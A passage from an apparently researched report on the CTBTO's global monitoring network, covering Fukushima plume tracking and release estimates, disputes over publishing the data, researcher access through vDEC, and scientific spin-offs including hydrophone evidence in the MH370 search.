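Isotopes were less reliable as a guide to what was happening inside the reactors. Butler's *Radiation Data from Japanese Disaster Starts to Filter out*, written for Nature within days of the accident, quoted Lars-Erik De Geer of the Swedish Defence Research Institute, who had access to the data. De Geer noted that the stations had found little zirconium or barium, which Chernobyl had released, and the early readings suggested to him that no large meltdown had taken place. In fact the fuel in three reactors had melted, but most of the solid material had stayed inside.

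The network could also miss dense parts of the plume. On 20 March, Natural Resources Canada flew radiation detectors off Vancouver Island and measured 30 to 70 becquerels of xenon-133 per cubic metre, as *Aerial Measurement of Radioxenon Concentration off the West Coast of Vancouver Island* (2011) reports. That is at least 30 times the maximum recorded at any IMS station outside Japan. The count rate varied by almost a factor of two over about 15 kilometres, while neighbouring IMS stations are often thousands of kilometres apart. Of the ground stations whose xenon data Stohl and colleagues used, the two nearest that coast, at Sidney in Canada and Richland in the United States, were not part of the IMS.

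### Predicting where the plume would go

Atmospheric transport modelling estimates how radioactive material spreads between monitoring stations. FLEXPART, the program that the CTBTO uses, releases a large number of simulated particles at the source and moves each one with the wind, adding small random movements to represent turbulence. The number of particles near a station at a given time indicates how much of the release should be there. In 2011 analysts knew where the material was coming from, so they could run the model forwards.

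The IDC modelled the plume's spread once a day and posted the results on its secure website for member states. Each run started from 12 March and used weather forecasts to extend three days into the future. Nobody yet knew how much the plant was releasing, so the modellers assumed a steady release totalling about 10¹⁶ becquerels, the amount released by a one-kiloton nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. They left out radioactive decay and the removal of particles by rain. The forecasts could therefore show when the plume might reach a station but not how much radioactivity it would bring.

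The CTBTO says the forecasts were "95% correct" because the material mostly reached the stations within hours of the predicted time. That figure covers only timing. Stohl and colleagues ran the same program with better information. Their model reproduced the arrival of xenon in Stockholm and Hawaii well but overestimated the peak at Richland by a factor of about three. Most of its xenon values fell within a factor of five of the measurements.

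### Estimating the size of the release

Scientists can also use the model to estimate how much a plant released. The simplest way is to divide a measured concentration by the one the model gives for a release of known size. Austria's weather service, ZAMG, did this with readings from Sacramento and Takasaki. In a bulletin of 22 March, carried by WeatherOnline (2011), it estimated the release of iodine-131 at about 10¹⁷ becquerels a day. The same day, it estimated that 66 petabecquerels (6.6 × 10¹⁶ becquerels) of caesium-137 had escaped in the first four days.

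Stohl and colleagues wanted to know when the material had escaped, and from what height. They divided the period from 10 March to 20 April into 324 intervals of three hours and the air above the plant into three layers, which gave 972 unknown quantities. For each one they ran FLEXPART separately with a million particles, to see what a unit release at that time and height would add to the readings at each station. In matrix form,

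y = Mx

where x is the list of 972 releases, y is the list of predicted readings, and M contains the contribution of each unit release to each reading.

The difficulty lies in going from y back to x. The team had 906 usable xenon readings from 17 stations, and very different releases can fit so few readings almost equally well. They therefore began with a first guess, which they based on the amount of fuel in the reactors and on the recorded times of venting and explosions. They then looked for the releases that made the following sum as small as possible:

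J = Σ (measured − predicted)² / σ² + Σ (x − first guess)² / s² + a penalty for abrupt changes

Here σ is the uncertainty of each reading, including model error, and s is the uncertainty of the first guess. A solution scores badly if it fits the measurements poorly, is far from the first guess, or varies sharply from one interval to the next without a known event to explain the change.

Researchers estimating the release also had to correct each xenon reading for radioactive decay. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about 5.25 days, so the fraction left after t days is 2^(−t/5.25), or about 14 per cent after 15 days. A reading of 0.1 becquerels per cubic metre on 26 March therefore corresponds to about 0.72 at the time of the earthquake. Without the correction, a release estimate based on that reading would be about seven times too low.

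The estimated release of xenon-133 was 15.3 exabecquerels (an exabecquerel is 10¹⁸ becquerels), with an uncertainty range of 12.2 to 18.3. This is more than twice the Chernobyl release. It also exceeds the 12.4 exabecquerels that the three reactors contained when they shut down, because iodine-133 in the fuel decays into xenon-133, raising the amount available to about 14.4. The reactors had evidently lost all of their xenon-133 by 15 March.

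The xenon estimate changed relatively little when the team varied its assumptions. Multiplying the first guess by factors from 0.2 to 5 gave results between 92 and 125 per cent of the original estimate. A separate calculation, which treated the atmosphere as a few large, well-mixed boxes, gave 16.7 exabecquerels.

The caesium-137 release was much harder to estimate. The estimate was 36.6 petabecquerels, about 43 per cent of the Chernobyl release, with a range of 20.1 to 53.1. The same changes to the first guess produced totals between 63 and 179 per cent of that figure. Caesium travels on particles, which rain removes, so if the model puts rain in the wrong place, the estimated release will also be wrong. Switching to a different set of weather data lowered the total by 32 per cent.

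The IMS readings alone could not determine how much caesium was released, so the team added Japanese, Taiwanese and European measurements. The estimate depended heavily on which measurements it used. Compared with the full set, air measurements from Japan alone gave a total 41 per cent lower, and measurements from outside Japan, most of them from IMS stations, gave one 50 per cent higher. Distant stations were valuable because they could pick up releases that blew out to sea, which Japanese stations missed. However, errors about rain could accumulate most over the long distances to these stations.

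Most other estimates of the caesium release have been lower. A Japanese group had already estimated 13 petabecquerels in 2011. *Estimation of the Cesium-137 Source Term* reports that Winiarek and colleagues obtained 12 from concentrations in the air. A later calculation that also used measurements of fallout on the ground gave 11.6 to 19.3, entirely below the range from Stohl and colleagues. The xenon estimate looks sound, but their central figure for caesium is probably too high.

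Later evidence also counts against their explanation for part of the caesium. They noticed that emissions dropped sharply on 19 March, when crews began to spray water on the spent-fuel pool of reactor 4, and suggested that fuel in the pool had been a source. Stoehlker and colleagues inferred from the constant caesium ratio that the material very probably came from the same source throughout. This inference is not conclusive, since the pool also held fuel removed from the reactor only months earlier. But when the plant's operator emptied the pool in 2013 and 2014, it found the fuel largely intact.

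The measurements also helped climate scientists. In *Atmospheric removal times of the aerosol-bound radionuclides 137Cs and 131I*, Wotawa, Stohl and Kristiansen (2012) used them to work out how long particles stay in the air, which air-quality and climate models need to represent correctly.

### The cost to verification

For some weeks the release interfered with the network's main job of detecting nuclear tests, because a small leak from a test would have been very hard to pick out. Xenon-133, which can leak from an underground test, is normally below a thousandth of a becquerel per cubic metre at IMS stations. Within two weeks of the accident, every xenon station in the northern hemisphere had detected it from Fukushima, at peak levels at least 100 times higher than normal.

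Xenon-133 decays by a factor of about a thousand over ten half-lives, or about 52 days. This fits the measured levels, which took about two months to come close to normal and had fully returned to normal by mid-June. In the meantime, fresh xenon-135 would still have been a strong sign of a new release, because its half-life is only nine hours and almost none from the plume remained after a few days. Seismic stations could still have detected an explosion, but the CTBTO would have found it harder to prove that the explosion was nuclear.

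The Takasaki station was affected most. Xenon there reached thousands of becquerels per cubic metre, far more than the detector could measure, and traces of one sample left in the equipment contaminated the next. Stohl and colleagues excluded all of the station's xenon data. France's national data centre had to use special procedures to analyse a sample from Takasaki, according to an abstract in the CTBTO's *Session on the 11 March 2011 Japanese Event and Its Aftermath* (2022). Caesium also got into the building and kept appearing in the particle readings when there was probably none in the air outside.

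The xenon system recovered. In April 2013, two months after a North Korean nuclear test, Takasaki recorded three significant xenon-133 detections. *Inverse modelling analysis of the radioxenon detections in Takasaki, April 2013* (2015) examined them with the same kind of calculation that Stohl and colleagues had used. No state is known to have carried out a nuclear test in the spring of 2011, so the loss of sensitivity had no known consequences. Still, outsiders most want radionuclide data during a reactor accident, when the data are least useful for verification.

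### The dispute over publication

By mid-March, 120 member states and about 1,200 scientific institutions had access to the CTBTO's data and analyses, but the public did not. Butler reported that the CTBTO was sending its members detailed readings every day but could not publish them because the member states had never given it that role in nuclear accidents. Meanwhile, the organization's website listed monitoring such accidents among the network's civil benefits.

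In the United States, the environmental group Friends of the Earth (2011) was among those calling for openness, and asked President Obama in a letter to release all the government's radiation data at once. De Geer, who had once run the CTBTO's radionuclide development unit, told Butler that "all this should be totally open". He thought that Swedish law allowed his country to do what it liked with the data, but called confidentiality a "grey zone". Gerhard Wotawa of ZAMG believed that Austria was entitled to use the data.

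Austria acted on that belief when ZAMG published maps and forecasts of the plume and summaries of the CTBTO data. ZAMG's website received hundreds of thousands of visits. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian disarmament official, later recalled that the government had needed only "a very short discussion" to decide on publication. He thought secrecy could be justified when states suspect a nuclear test, but not in a nuclear disaster. Germany and the Philippines later released data too. The Vietnamese press regularly published the Philippine Nuclear Research Institute's readings from its station at Tanay, and requests for information at Germany's radiation protection agency rose from about 30,000 a day to 1.3 million. These details come from *Nuclear knowledge* (2013), a Columbia Journalism Review article by Peter Rickwood, a former CTBTO press officer.

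The main weakness of the treaty's confidentiality clause was that any of more than 100 governments could decide for itself that the clause did not apply. This worked well enough in 2011 because Austria was willing to publish, but it left the public dependent on which governments took that view. All three governments had ratified the treaty long before, so the episode may have strengthened their support but cannot have won their ratification.

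The CTBTO spoke to the press, and by its own count more than 600 news outlets cited the data. Television stations showed its animated forecasts, which it had made for member states. In its public statement of 13 April, the CTBTO named the isotopes, gave the dates they had reached each region, and said that levels outside Japan were far below anything harmful, but it did not give the concentrations. In its bulletin of 25 March, on WeatherOnline's *Accident in the Japanese NPP Fukushima* (2011), ZAMG explained that a detection at one of the CTBTO's sensitive stations by no means indicated harmful radioactivity.

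The CTBTO says that its data allowed states to give "reliable information to concerned populations". This was true for people in Europe and North America, who were in little danger and needed reassurance, but much less so for those near the plant. Japanese authorities held back local measurements that US military aircraft had made, and some evacuees fled in the same direction as the plume, according to a news report excerpted in SEJ's *Japanese Authorities Sat on Data Showing Radiation Spread* (2012). The IMS could not have replaced those measurements, because its only station within a few hundred kilometres needed three days for each sample and lost power on the worst day.

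### The CTBTO's role in radiation emergencies

On 17 March, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization asked for the CTBTO's data, and the CTBTO began sharing them almost immediately. About a week later, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon held a video conference with the heads of the relevant organizations, who agreed to work more closely together and reassess how they responded to nuclear accidents. The IAEA also gave the CTBTO its estimate of what the plant was releasing, so the forecasts could finally include quantities, according to the CTBTO's *International organizations to re-assess nuclear emergency response framework*.

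In 2012 the CTBTO joined the Inter-Agency Committee on Radiological and Nuclear Emergencies, which was formed after the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA coordinates the committee, and its members maintain a joint plan that sets out what each organization does in an accident. On 30 June 2016 the CTBTO and the IAEA signed a practical arrangement based on that plan.

Under the plan, as described in CTBTO (2016), the CTBTO provides particle and noble gas readings in real time during an emergency, including confirmation when a station has detected nothing. That confirmation allows a government to tell its public that the plume has not arrived, and modellers to rule out releases that would have reached the station. After the emergency, the CTBTO supplies its measurements and advises on where the material went.

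The CTBTO therefore no longer has to wait for a letter from another agency before it can help. The new arrangement covers exchange between organizations, but not publication. It also doesn't make the stations faster, since a filter still needs 72 hours. An agency deciding in the first day or two whether to evacuate people will have to rely on instruments closer to the accident.

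## Access for researchers through the virtual Data Exploitation Centre

Tsunami centres and emergency agencies receive IMS data under agreements written for them. Universities and research institutes got a regular channel in 2011, when the CTBTO began signing contracts through its virtual Data Exploitation Centre (vDEC). vDEC is a procedure in which an outside organization proposes a study, signs a free contract and receives recordings from the CTBTO's archive.

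Scientists had already shown their interest in June 2009, when, by the CTBTO's count, about 600 people, some 500 of them scientists, came to Vienna for a conference on independent assessments of the verification system. The CTBTO also hoped to benefit from their work. *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science* (2018), a conference abstract on vDEC, says that outside studies improve the monitoring algorithms and help to separate explosions from what the CTBTO treats as noise. A similar abstract, *Civil and Scientific applications of CTBTO infrasound technology* (2019), describes the studies only as "potentially helping".

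The Commission was able to open vDEC to researchers without settling its old dispute over confidentiality, because vDEC applies the policy the Commission had already approved for the Secretariat's contractors. That policy allows contractors to use the data for research on the monitoring system "or for the purposes stated in the contracts" (CTBTO). A biologist who signs a free contract to study whale migration therefore counts as a contractor, and the study falls within the policy.

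### Making a request

According to the CTBTO's current *vDec* page, generally only organizations may apply, and they must be willing and able to sign the contract. This makes access difficult for independent scholars. An earlier version of the page offered the data to "scientists and researchers from many different disciplines".

An applicant fills in a web form and sends an email describing the project and what the data are for. The CTBTO limits the data it releases by time and geography, so a biologist might ask for two years of recordings from one hydrophone station but not the network's entire archive. Staff then check that the project is scientifically viable and fits the policy. The published conditions do not define "viable", which leaves the staff some discretion.

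The CTBTO asks applicants to allow two to four weeks for a response. After approval, the CTBTO, every participant in the research and the person legally responsible for their organization must sign a confidentiality contract. A university's legal office could easily take longer to review the contract than the CTBTO took to review the proposal.

The Commission's earlier rules for contractors apply, including the ban on passing data on and the limit of three people who may request data. The organization must state their nationalities. The CTBTO provides the recordings "as is", with no promise about their quality. If the study later needs other data, the policy requires an amendment to the contract.

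Researchers may publish their findings but not the raw data. The policy requires them to send the Secretariat an advance copy of the paper, and the Secretariat checks that it contains only the scientific results. Authors may show data in a journal, but only as much as those results require.

### How many people use it

At the end of 2025, vDEC had 28 active contracts, with 60 users in 13 countries. The CTBTO reported signing "several" new contracts that year but gave no exact number. By comparison, 527 people already had accounts through their governments in 2003.

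It is hard to tell whether vDEC is growing. The 2018 abstract and the abstract of *CTBTO Virtual Data Exploitation Centre (VDEC) as a Way to Access Data* (Kusmierczyk-Michulec, Phiri and colleagues, 2023) both announced overviews of the contracts signed so far, but neither includes any numbers.

The archive is very large for so few users. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2014* (2015) put it at more than 13 years of data and the 2025 report at about 30, so the two reports evidently counted differently. *The Hunt for Secret Nuclear Tests Digs Up Scientific Gold* gives the daily intake as 16 gigabytes, or nearly six terabytes a year. If the average contract covered ten stations for two years, the 28 contracts would cover 560 station-years of recordings, which the 293 certified stations produce in less than two years.

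The figures understate scientific use. They leave out completed contracts and people who download recordings that host states have published. Many scientists in signatory states can also work through their national data centres instead. A streaming service that the CTBTO reports on alongside its software for those centres delivered an average of 600 gigabytes a month in 2024 and 1.8 terabytes a month by the end of 2025.

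Scientists in states that have not signed the treaty have a harder time getting access. *Nuclear monitoring body urges scientists to use its data* (Rabesandratana, 2015) reports that in June 2015 the CTBTO hoped these scientists would look for partners who could help them get some of the data.

### Stations that host states have opened

Since December 2014, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have published the recordings of all the hydroacoustic stations on their territory. These are the shore station on Tristan da Cunha and four of the six hydrophone stations, at Cape Leeuwin in Australia, Diego Garcia, Ascension Island and Wake Island. The data go to IRIS, an American consortium that stores seismic recordings and gives them to anyone without conditions.

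*The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* shows how little effort this route takes. Thirteen lines of Python code were enough to fetch and plot ten minutes of sound from Wake Island. A researcher can check within seconds whether an event appears in the recordings, and can also process new data almost as they arrive. vDEC supplies only archived data, so researchers cannot use it to watch for events in near real time.

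| Route | Who can use it | Data available | Speed | Passing data on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National data centre | Authorized users in signatory states | All IMS data and IDC products | Near real time | Confidentiality clause applies |
| vDEC | Organizations with an approved project | What the project needs, from the archive | Two to four weeks for a reply, then a contract | Prohibited |
| Release by the host state | Anyone | The host's own stations | Near real time for the open hydrophones | Unrestricted |

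Two hydrophone stations remain closed, one in Chile's Juan Fernández Islands and one in the French Crozet Islands. Four shore stations are also closed, but secrecy protects little at two of them because nearby public seismometers probably make almost identical recordings. The other two, on Socorro in Mexico and Flores in Portugal, seem to have no public substitute.

The three governments that publish their data openly could stop at any time, and the CTBTO could not prevent it. Some supporting information also remains closed. Hydrophones drift on their moorings, and the CTBTO gives their latest positions only to registered vDEC users, so a researcher who needs exact positions may have to sign a contract even to work with open recordings.

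### Should the data be open?

One argument for keeping the data closed is that host states own their stations, so the network could lose a station if it published recordings without the host's consent. Another is that hydrophones also pick up ships, which may worry navies. Zerbo, by then head of the CTBTO, recalled that it was not easy at first to persuade members to share data.

This is a good argument for asking the host, but it doesn't justify closing the recordings of a host that is content to publish them. Three governments with large navies have opened their hydrophones, and two of them, the British and the American, operate nuclear-armed submarines. The CTBTO has also loosened its reading of the treaty. When it upgraded its online services for member states, it said that those states and their institutions were free to use the data for disaster mitigation, including tsunami warning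 and tracking radiation after nuclear accidents.

The scientific case for open data is that it lets researchers check each other's results. A team that suspects an error in a vDEC study cannot simply ask the researchers for the recordings, but must apply for them with its own project, which the CTBTO has to approve. The contract also favours scientists who know in advance what to look for. Many discoveries come from browsing, and a researcher can't easily write a proposal for an unexpected signal. *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* makes this point, but acknowledges that scientists have done excellent work with vDEC data.

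Zerbo told Rabesandratana that for many developing countries "nuclear testing monitoring is not their priority", so the CTBTO had to look at the spin-offs. Open data might make those spin-offs a weaker reason to join the treaty, because countries could get them without joining. Brazil and Argentina had raised a similar objection in 2005 to giving the United States tsunami data.

Yet in a February 2015 column for The Hindu, Zerbo himself had urged Indian institutions to start scientific cooperation with the CTBTO before India signed the treaty. He hoped this would build familiarity and trust and could eventually bring India into the exchange of data. On this view, the data are a way to introduce countries to the treaty rather than a reward for joining it. Nine Indians and 12 Pakistanis had registered for that year's conference in Vienna when Rabesandratana wrote.

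Rabesandratana reported that India and Pakistan were each waiting for the other to sign, so India's continued absence may be little evidence for or against either approach. Besides missing the hydrophone recordings, a state that stays outside has no access to the event bulletins or most of the radionuclide data, and no vote on the budget. Opening seismic, underwater and infrasound recordings therefore seems to weaken the incentive to join only slightly, and it benefits science considerably. The case for opening radionuclide data is weaker, because someone could use the data to publicly accuse a state of nuclear testing before analysts had ruled out a reactor or a medical isotope plant.

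### Whales, sea temperature and volcanoes

Different blue whale populations sing different songs, so biologists can tell from a recording which population was present. In 2020 Cerchio and colleagues described a new type of blue whale song from the Arabian Sea and the western Indian Ocean, which suggests that the whales there may form a distinct population. *The Hydroacoustic Network* cites their paper as an example of research that used recordings from the northern group of hydrophones at Diego Garcia.

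Those hydrophones have been out of service for many years. The CTBTO tested the cable from the shore in 2025, ordered a replacement section and scheduled the repair for 2026. Meanwhile, biologists lose the later part of the record and have no say in when the repair takes place.

Researchers can also use underwater sound to measure the temperature of the sea. Sound travels faster in warmer water, by roughly 4 metres per second for each degree at the depths where it travels farthest. If two earthquakes occur years apart on the same patch of a fault, their sound takes the same route to a hydrophone, and a change in its travel time shows how much the water along the route has warmed or cooled. Researchers work out when each earthquake occurred from its seismic waves.

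The change is tiny. Over 3,000 kilometres the sound takes about 2,000 seconds. If the water warms by a hundredth of a degree, the speed rises by about 0.04 metres per second, so the sound arrives earlier by

2,000 × 0.04 / 1,500 ≈ 0.05 seconds

A hydrophone that had drifted 80 metres towards the earthquake would produce the same result, so its exact position matters. The method is attractive because it averages the temperature over a whole stretch of ocean, including deep water, whereas a thermometer measures one point. Its coverage depends on where earthquakes repeat.

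Metz and colleagues (2016) detected activity at Monowai, a submarine volcano north-east of New Zealand, at what their paper's title calls "ultra-long-range". *The Hydroacoustic Network* mentions the study as an example of good work done through vDEC. A distant hydrophone may provide the only continuous record of a volcano that nobody can see from the surface.

Infrasound serves a similar purpose for volcanoes on land. Fourteen infrasound stations recorded the eruption of Kelud, on the Indonesian island of Java, on 14 February 2014. The farthest was about 11,000 kilometres away. The CTBTO called it the largest eruption that IMS infrasound stations had yet detected. Because volcanic ash can clog jet engines, the CTBTO began working with the centres that warn airlines about ash, and with the European research project ARISE, on a system to notify the centres of eruptions.

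The speed of infrasound limits what such a system can do. A signal needs some ten hours to travel 11,000 kilometres, and one from Kelud would have taken about 100 minutes to reach even the station on the Cocos Islands, roughly 1,800 kilometres away. The system could still help where cloud hides a remote volcano from satellites, but its warning would come too late for an aircraft that was already close.

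Scientists can also use infrasound from an eruption to study the atmosphere it has crossed. Infrasound from a distant source usually travels up to a layer tens of kilometres high, where wind and temperature bend it back to the ground. Crosswinds shift the direction from which it seems to come. For sound moving at 300 metres per second, a crosswind of 30 metres per second along the whole path causes a shift of about six degrees. By comparing the apparent direction with the true direction of the volcano, scientists can estimate winds at heights that weather balloons do not reach. However, several combinations of wind and temperature can produce the same shift, so they need other data to choose between them.

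The network is well placed to detect one-off events such as meteors because it monitors the whole world at once. Scientists used its data to estimate the position, altitude, size and energy of the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013, according to the CTBTO. A UN committee on outer space and the B612 Foundation, a private group concerned with asteroid impacts, also took an interest. Searchers have also used hydrophone data to look for a missing airliner and a lost submarine, which the next two sections cover.

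### The Science and Technology conferences

The CTBTO still brings scientists to Vienna, now through CTBT: Science and Technology, a conference it holds every two years. About 1,000 people took part in 2015. The eighth conference, in September 2025, had more than 2,100 participants, 111 talks and 526 electronic posters. It received nearly 900 abstracts, according to The Astana Times' *World Nears Record Nuclear Test Hiatus, Says CTBTO Head at Vienna Conference*. The 2023 conference also ran online, so recent totals may include people who did not travel.

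Conference attendance is a poor measure of research with IMS data, because diplomats, station operators and staff of national data centres also attend. In 2025 there were about 35 participants for every vDEC user. The conferences do give the CTBTO a way to find methods it can adopt, and they are open to scientists from states that have not signed the treaty.

### From research to test detection

In 2014 the CTBTO listed several projects from earlier conferences that it was following up, including the MB3, an infrasound sensor that can calibrate itself. The CTBTO tested the first self-calibrating sensor at a station that year. Self-calibration improves verification because a sensor whose response has changed unnoticed gives the wrong size for an explosion.

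The list also included cross-correlation, a way of finding a weak event by its resemblance to a known one. Two explosions at the same place send waves along the same paths, so a station records almost the same pattern both times, even if one is much smaller. A computer slides the recording of the known event along new data and calculates at each step

r = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

where a is the known recording and b the new one. The value of r is 1 if the two have exactly the same shape, whatever their size, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A small test at North Korea's established site could stand out this way even where an analyst saw only noise. By 2025 the CTBTO was building the technique into the software with which its experts would help a member state identify an event. It works only near a past event, so it cannot find the first test at a new site.

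Another item on the list was association, the step of deciding which signals at different stations belong to the same event. Here the CTBTO has come closest to changing its daily routine, with a program called NET-VISA. It looks for the set of events that best explains all the signals together, using Bayes' rule:

P(events | signals) ∝ P(signals | events) × P(events)

The first term on the right is the probability of the observed signals if those events had happened, and it also accounts for stations that should have detected something and didn't. The second is the prior, the probability of such events before anyone looks at the signals. Many faint signals that are unconvincing individually can together make an event credible.

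The CTBTO was already testing NET-VISA in 2014. In 2025 Working Group B accepted the program's event list, produced with long-term priors, as the starting point for the analysts' reviewed bulletin. A prior that relied too heavily on past earthquakes could make the program less likely to accept an event in a quiet region, where a government might choose to hide a test. The analysts' review offers some protection against that. The CTBTO said the aim was to give analysts a better starting point, but in its account of the decision it did not say how many more events they could expect to find.

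Open data have also helped outsiders learn more about a test. After North Korea's explosion of 3 September 2017, the seismic wave reached Wake Island, about 4,300 kilometres away, in 7 minutes and 25 seconds, and all six hydrophones there recorded it as a change in water pressure. The wave crossed them from the direction of the test site at about 15 kilometres per second, ten times the speed of sound in water. The International Seismological Centre used the arrivals at the three southern hydrophones to help locate the explosion.

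Two minutes later, the northern hydrophones picked up another wave, which had bounced off the Earth's core, but the island's public seismometer did not show it. CTBTO staff presented similar signals from several hydrophone stations at the 2021 conference. The hydrophones were not essential in 2017 because the explosion was large enough for seismic stations to detect easily. For a smaller test, a few extra signals recorded in mid-ocean could matter more to the estimated location.

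## Hydrophone records in the search for flight MH370, 2014 to 2026

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. It sent no position reports after the first 38 minutes, but it flew on for about seven hours, according to *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017), the final search report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). During that time the Boeing 777 kept exchanging automatic messages with a communications satellite. The timing of a message shows how far the aircraft was from the satellite, which places it somewhere on a curve on the Earth's surface. The last such curve, from 00:19 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), is called the seventh arc. Investigators think the aircraft ran out of fuel near it and crashed in the southern Indian Ocean, west of Australia.

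The arc is thousands of kilometres long, so an independent clue to the aircraft's position would have been very valuable. Two IMS hydrophone stations were operating in the Indian Ocean that night, one off Cape Leeuwin in south-western Australia and one at Diego Garcia. A third, in the French Crozet Islands, did not begin operating until 2017.

### How sound enters the deep sound channel

The IMS hydrophones hang in the deep sound channel, the layer of the ocean where sound travels slowest. Sound travels faster above this layer because the water is warmer, and faster below it because the pressure is higher. Sound waves bend towards slower water, so a wave that leaves the channel at a gentle angle repeatedly curves back into it without losing energy at the surface or the sea floor.

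Snell's law determines how gentle the angle has to be:

cos θ / c = constant

where θ is the wave's angle to the horizontal and c is the speed of sound at that depth. Suppose c is 1,520 metres per second at the surface, 1,485 in the slowest layer and 1,540 at the sea floor. A wave that crosses the slowest layer at less than about 12 degrees turns back before it reaches the surface. By the same law, a wave that starts at the surface must cross that layer at 12 degrees or more, so the channel cannot trap it. Above about 15 degrees the wave hits the sea floor as well.

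Sound from an aircraft hitting the sea therefore starts at the surface, usually above the channel. Most of it goes steeply down and bounces between the sea floor and the surface until it dies out, according to *Long-range underwater acoustic detection of aircraft surface impacts*, by Alec Duncan of Curtin University in Perth and David Dall'Osto of the University of Washington. The paper describes two ways for the sound to get into the channel. The sound can reflect off a sea floor that slopes downwards along its path, because each reflection flattens the wave's angle by twice the slope. This works only where the sea floor is shallow enough to lie within the channel. The aircraft can also crash where the channel comes close to the surface, as it does in cold subpolar water.

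The energy of the crash matters too. A Boeing 777 with empty tanks weighs roughly 170 tonnes. At 490 knots, or 252 metres per second, its kinetic energy is

½ × 170,000 × 252² ≈ 5.4 × 10⁹ joules

which is about the energy of 1.3 tonnes of TNT. A pilot who set the aircraft down on the water at 70 metres per second would release only about a thirteenth as much, spread over a longer time. In either case, only a small part of the energy becomes sound.

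### Bearing, distance and time

The difference between a sound's arrival times at two hydrophones of a triangle depends on its direction:

Δt = d cos θ / c

Here d is the distance between the two hydrophones, about two kilometres, and θ is the angle between the line joining them and the direction of the sound. The difference in arrival time is at most about 1.3 seconds. With only two hydrophones, the sound could have come from either side of the line, but the third hydrophone shows which. Near the most favourable angle, a timing error of about a hundredth of a second changes the measured direction by only half a degree, or about 14 kilometres to either side at a distance of 1,600 kilometres.

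A bearing does not give the distance to the source. To calculate that, an analyst has to know when the sound started and multiply its travel time by its speed. Sound takes about 22 minutes to travel 2,000 kilometres, so an error of ten minutes in the starting time changes the estimated distance by about 900 kilometres. Without a starting time, the analyst needs a second station, to find where the two bearings cross or to compare the arrival times.

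For MH370, the seventh arc gave investigators an approximate crash time and a line that a hydrophone bearing could cross. The part of the arc that searchers focused on is roughly 1,600 kilometres from the Cape Leeuwin station. Sound from a crash there just after the last satellite message would have reached the station at about 00:37 UTC.

### The signal off Western Australia

CTBTO scientists checked both stations soon after the aircraft disappeared and found nothing of interest. When the search moved to the southern Indian Ocean, Curtin University recovered some of its own underwater recorders, which it normally uses for environmental research such as studying whale calls. One of them, about 40 kilometres west of Rottnest Island near Perth, had picked up a clear signal just after 01:30 UTC. The researchers then went back to the Cape Leeuwin recordings and found a matching signal, which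 Curtin University's *Curtin researchers in search for acoustic evidence of MH370* describes as "almost buried in the background noise". Cape Leeuwin receives a lot of sound from the Southern Ocean and the Antarctic coast, which would help explain why the first check missed it.

The Rottnest recorder had a single hydrophone and could not give a direction, but the three at Cape Leeuwin gave a bearing of about 301 degrees (north-west). The difference between the arrival times at the two sites then gave an approximate distance. In a letter to the Australian Senate, the ATSB (2015) put the most likely source at 5.93°S, 77.22°E, nearly 5,000 kilometres from Cape Leeuwin, and the time of the event there at about 00:39. The time was compatible with the last satellite message, but the location was not, because it is far from the seventh arc.

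Curtin's summary, which the ATSB (2015) published with its definition of the search areas, considered three explanations. It judged the most likely to be that both instruments had recorded the same event, unrelated to the aircraft. The second, which Curtin thought unlikely, was that the signals came from different events. The Cape Leeuwin signal could then still be from the crash, and the place to search would be where its bearing crossed the satellite arc. The third was that the signal came from the crash and the satellite arc was wrong, which also seemed unlikely because so many people had examined the satellite data. In that case, Curtin suggested searching near the Chagos-Laccadive Ridge, at about 2.3°S, 73.7°E, in water less than 2,000 metres deep where the sea floor slopes down towards the east or south-east. Sound from the surface could have entered the channel towards Australia under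 these conditions.

The Journal (2014) reported that Duncan put the chance of a link to MH370 at less than 20 per cent. Later work made a natural source seem even more likely. Duncan and Dall'Osto found that low-level seismic activity produces signals from similar directions at Cape Leeuwin about once a day. At that rate, the chance of one arriving in any given hour is about 4 per cent, and the searchers would have been just as interested in signals from several other directions.

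Diego Garcia's records could not settle the matter because noise from seismic survey air guns covered any faint signal there, as Scientific American's *Hunt for Malaysian Airliner Bolstered by New Clue* reported in June 2014. A separate study, *Seismic and hydroacoustic analysis relevant to MH370*, found only three open stations that might have recorded the impact, one of them a seismic station too noisy to use. The study noted an interesting arrival at Cape Leeuwin, partly obscured by an Antarctic ice event. Its results were inconclusive, though they might favour a crash towards the south of the search region.

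### An F-35 crash heard from Wake Island

On 9 April 2019 a Japanese F-35A fighter crashed into the Pacific during a night training flight from Misawa, in northern Japan. Both groups of hydrophones at Wake Island, more than 3,000 kilometres away, recorded a sharp pulse about six seconds long. The signal showed that the IMS can detect an aircraft hitting the sea. Duncan and Dall'Osto asked whether this should change Curtin's conclusions about MH370.

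The researchers' model gave a much lower chance of detecting MH370 than the F-35. The F-35 crashed where the sea floor slopes away towards Wake Island and the sound channel lies close to the surface, so sound could enter the channel both by way of the slope and from near the surface. Along the bearing of the 2014 signal, very few places have a suitable slope, and the channel is too deep for sound to enter by the second route. The researchers did not rule out a link between the signal and MH370.

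Rough arithmetic supports their emphasis on location. If the fighter weighed 20 tonnes and hit the water at about the speed of sound in air, it had the energy of about 280 kilograms of TNT, roughly a fifth of the energy of a Boeing 777 at 490 knots. The Wake Island station still recorded the crash from twice as far away as Cape Leeuwin is from the arc. A larger crash is not necessarily easier to detect, because less of its sound may enter the channel.

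### Kadri's study of 2024 and poster of 2025

Usama Kadri, a mathematician at Cardiff University, thinks a violent crash near the arc would have left a trace. In 2024 he published a study of about 100 hours of IMS hydrophone data, recorded around the times of ten known aircraft crashes and the loss of an Argentine submarine. He reported a signal for every crash, at distances of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 kilometres. The signal from Air France flight 447, which fell into the Atlantic in 2009, was faint against the background noise, but its pressure reached three quarters of the F-35's.

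Some of the matches are weak. A strong signal at Cape Leeuwin at the time of the Lion Air crash may have come from something closer to the station, and noise, possibly from air guns, distorted the signal matched to the AirAsia crash. Kadri estimated that an unrelated signal would match a crash's time and direction by chance in less than 3 per cent of cases, or less than 12 per cent on looser assumptions. At 12 per cent, about one of the ten matches could be a coincidence.

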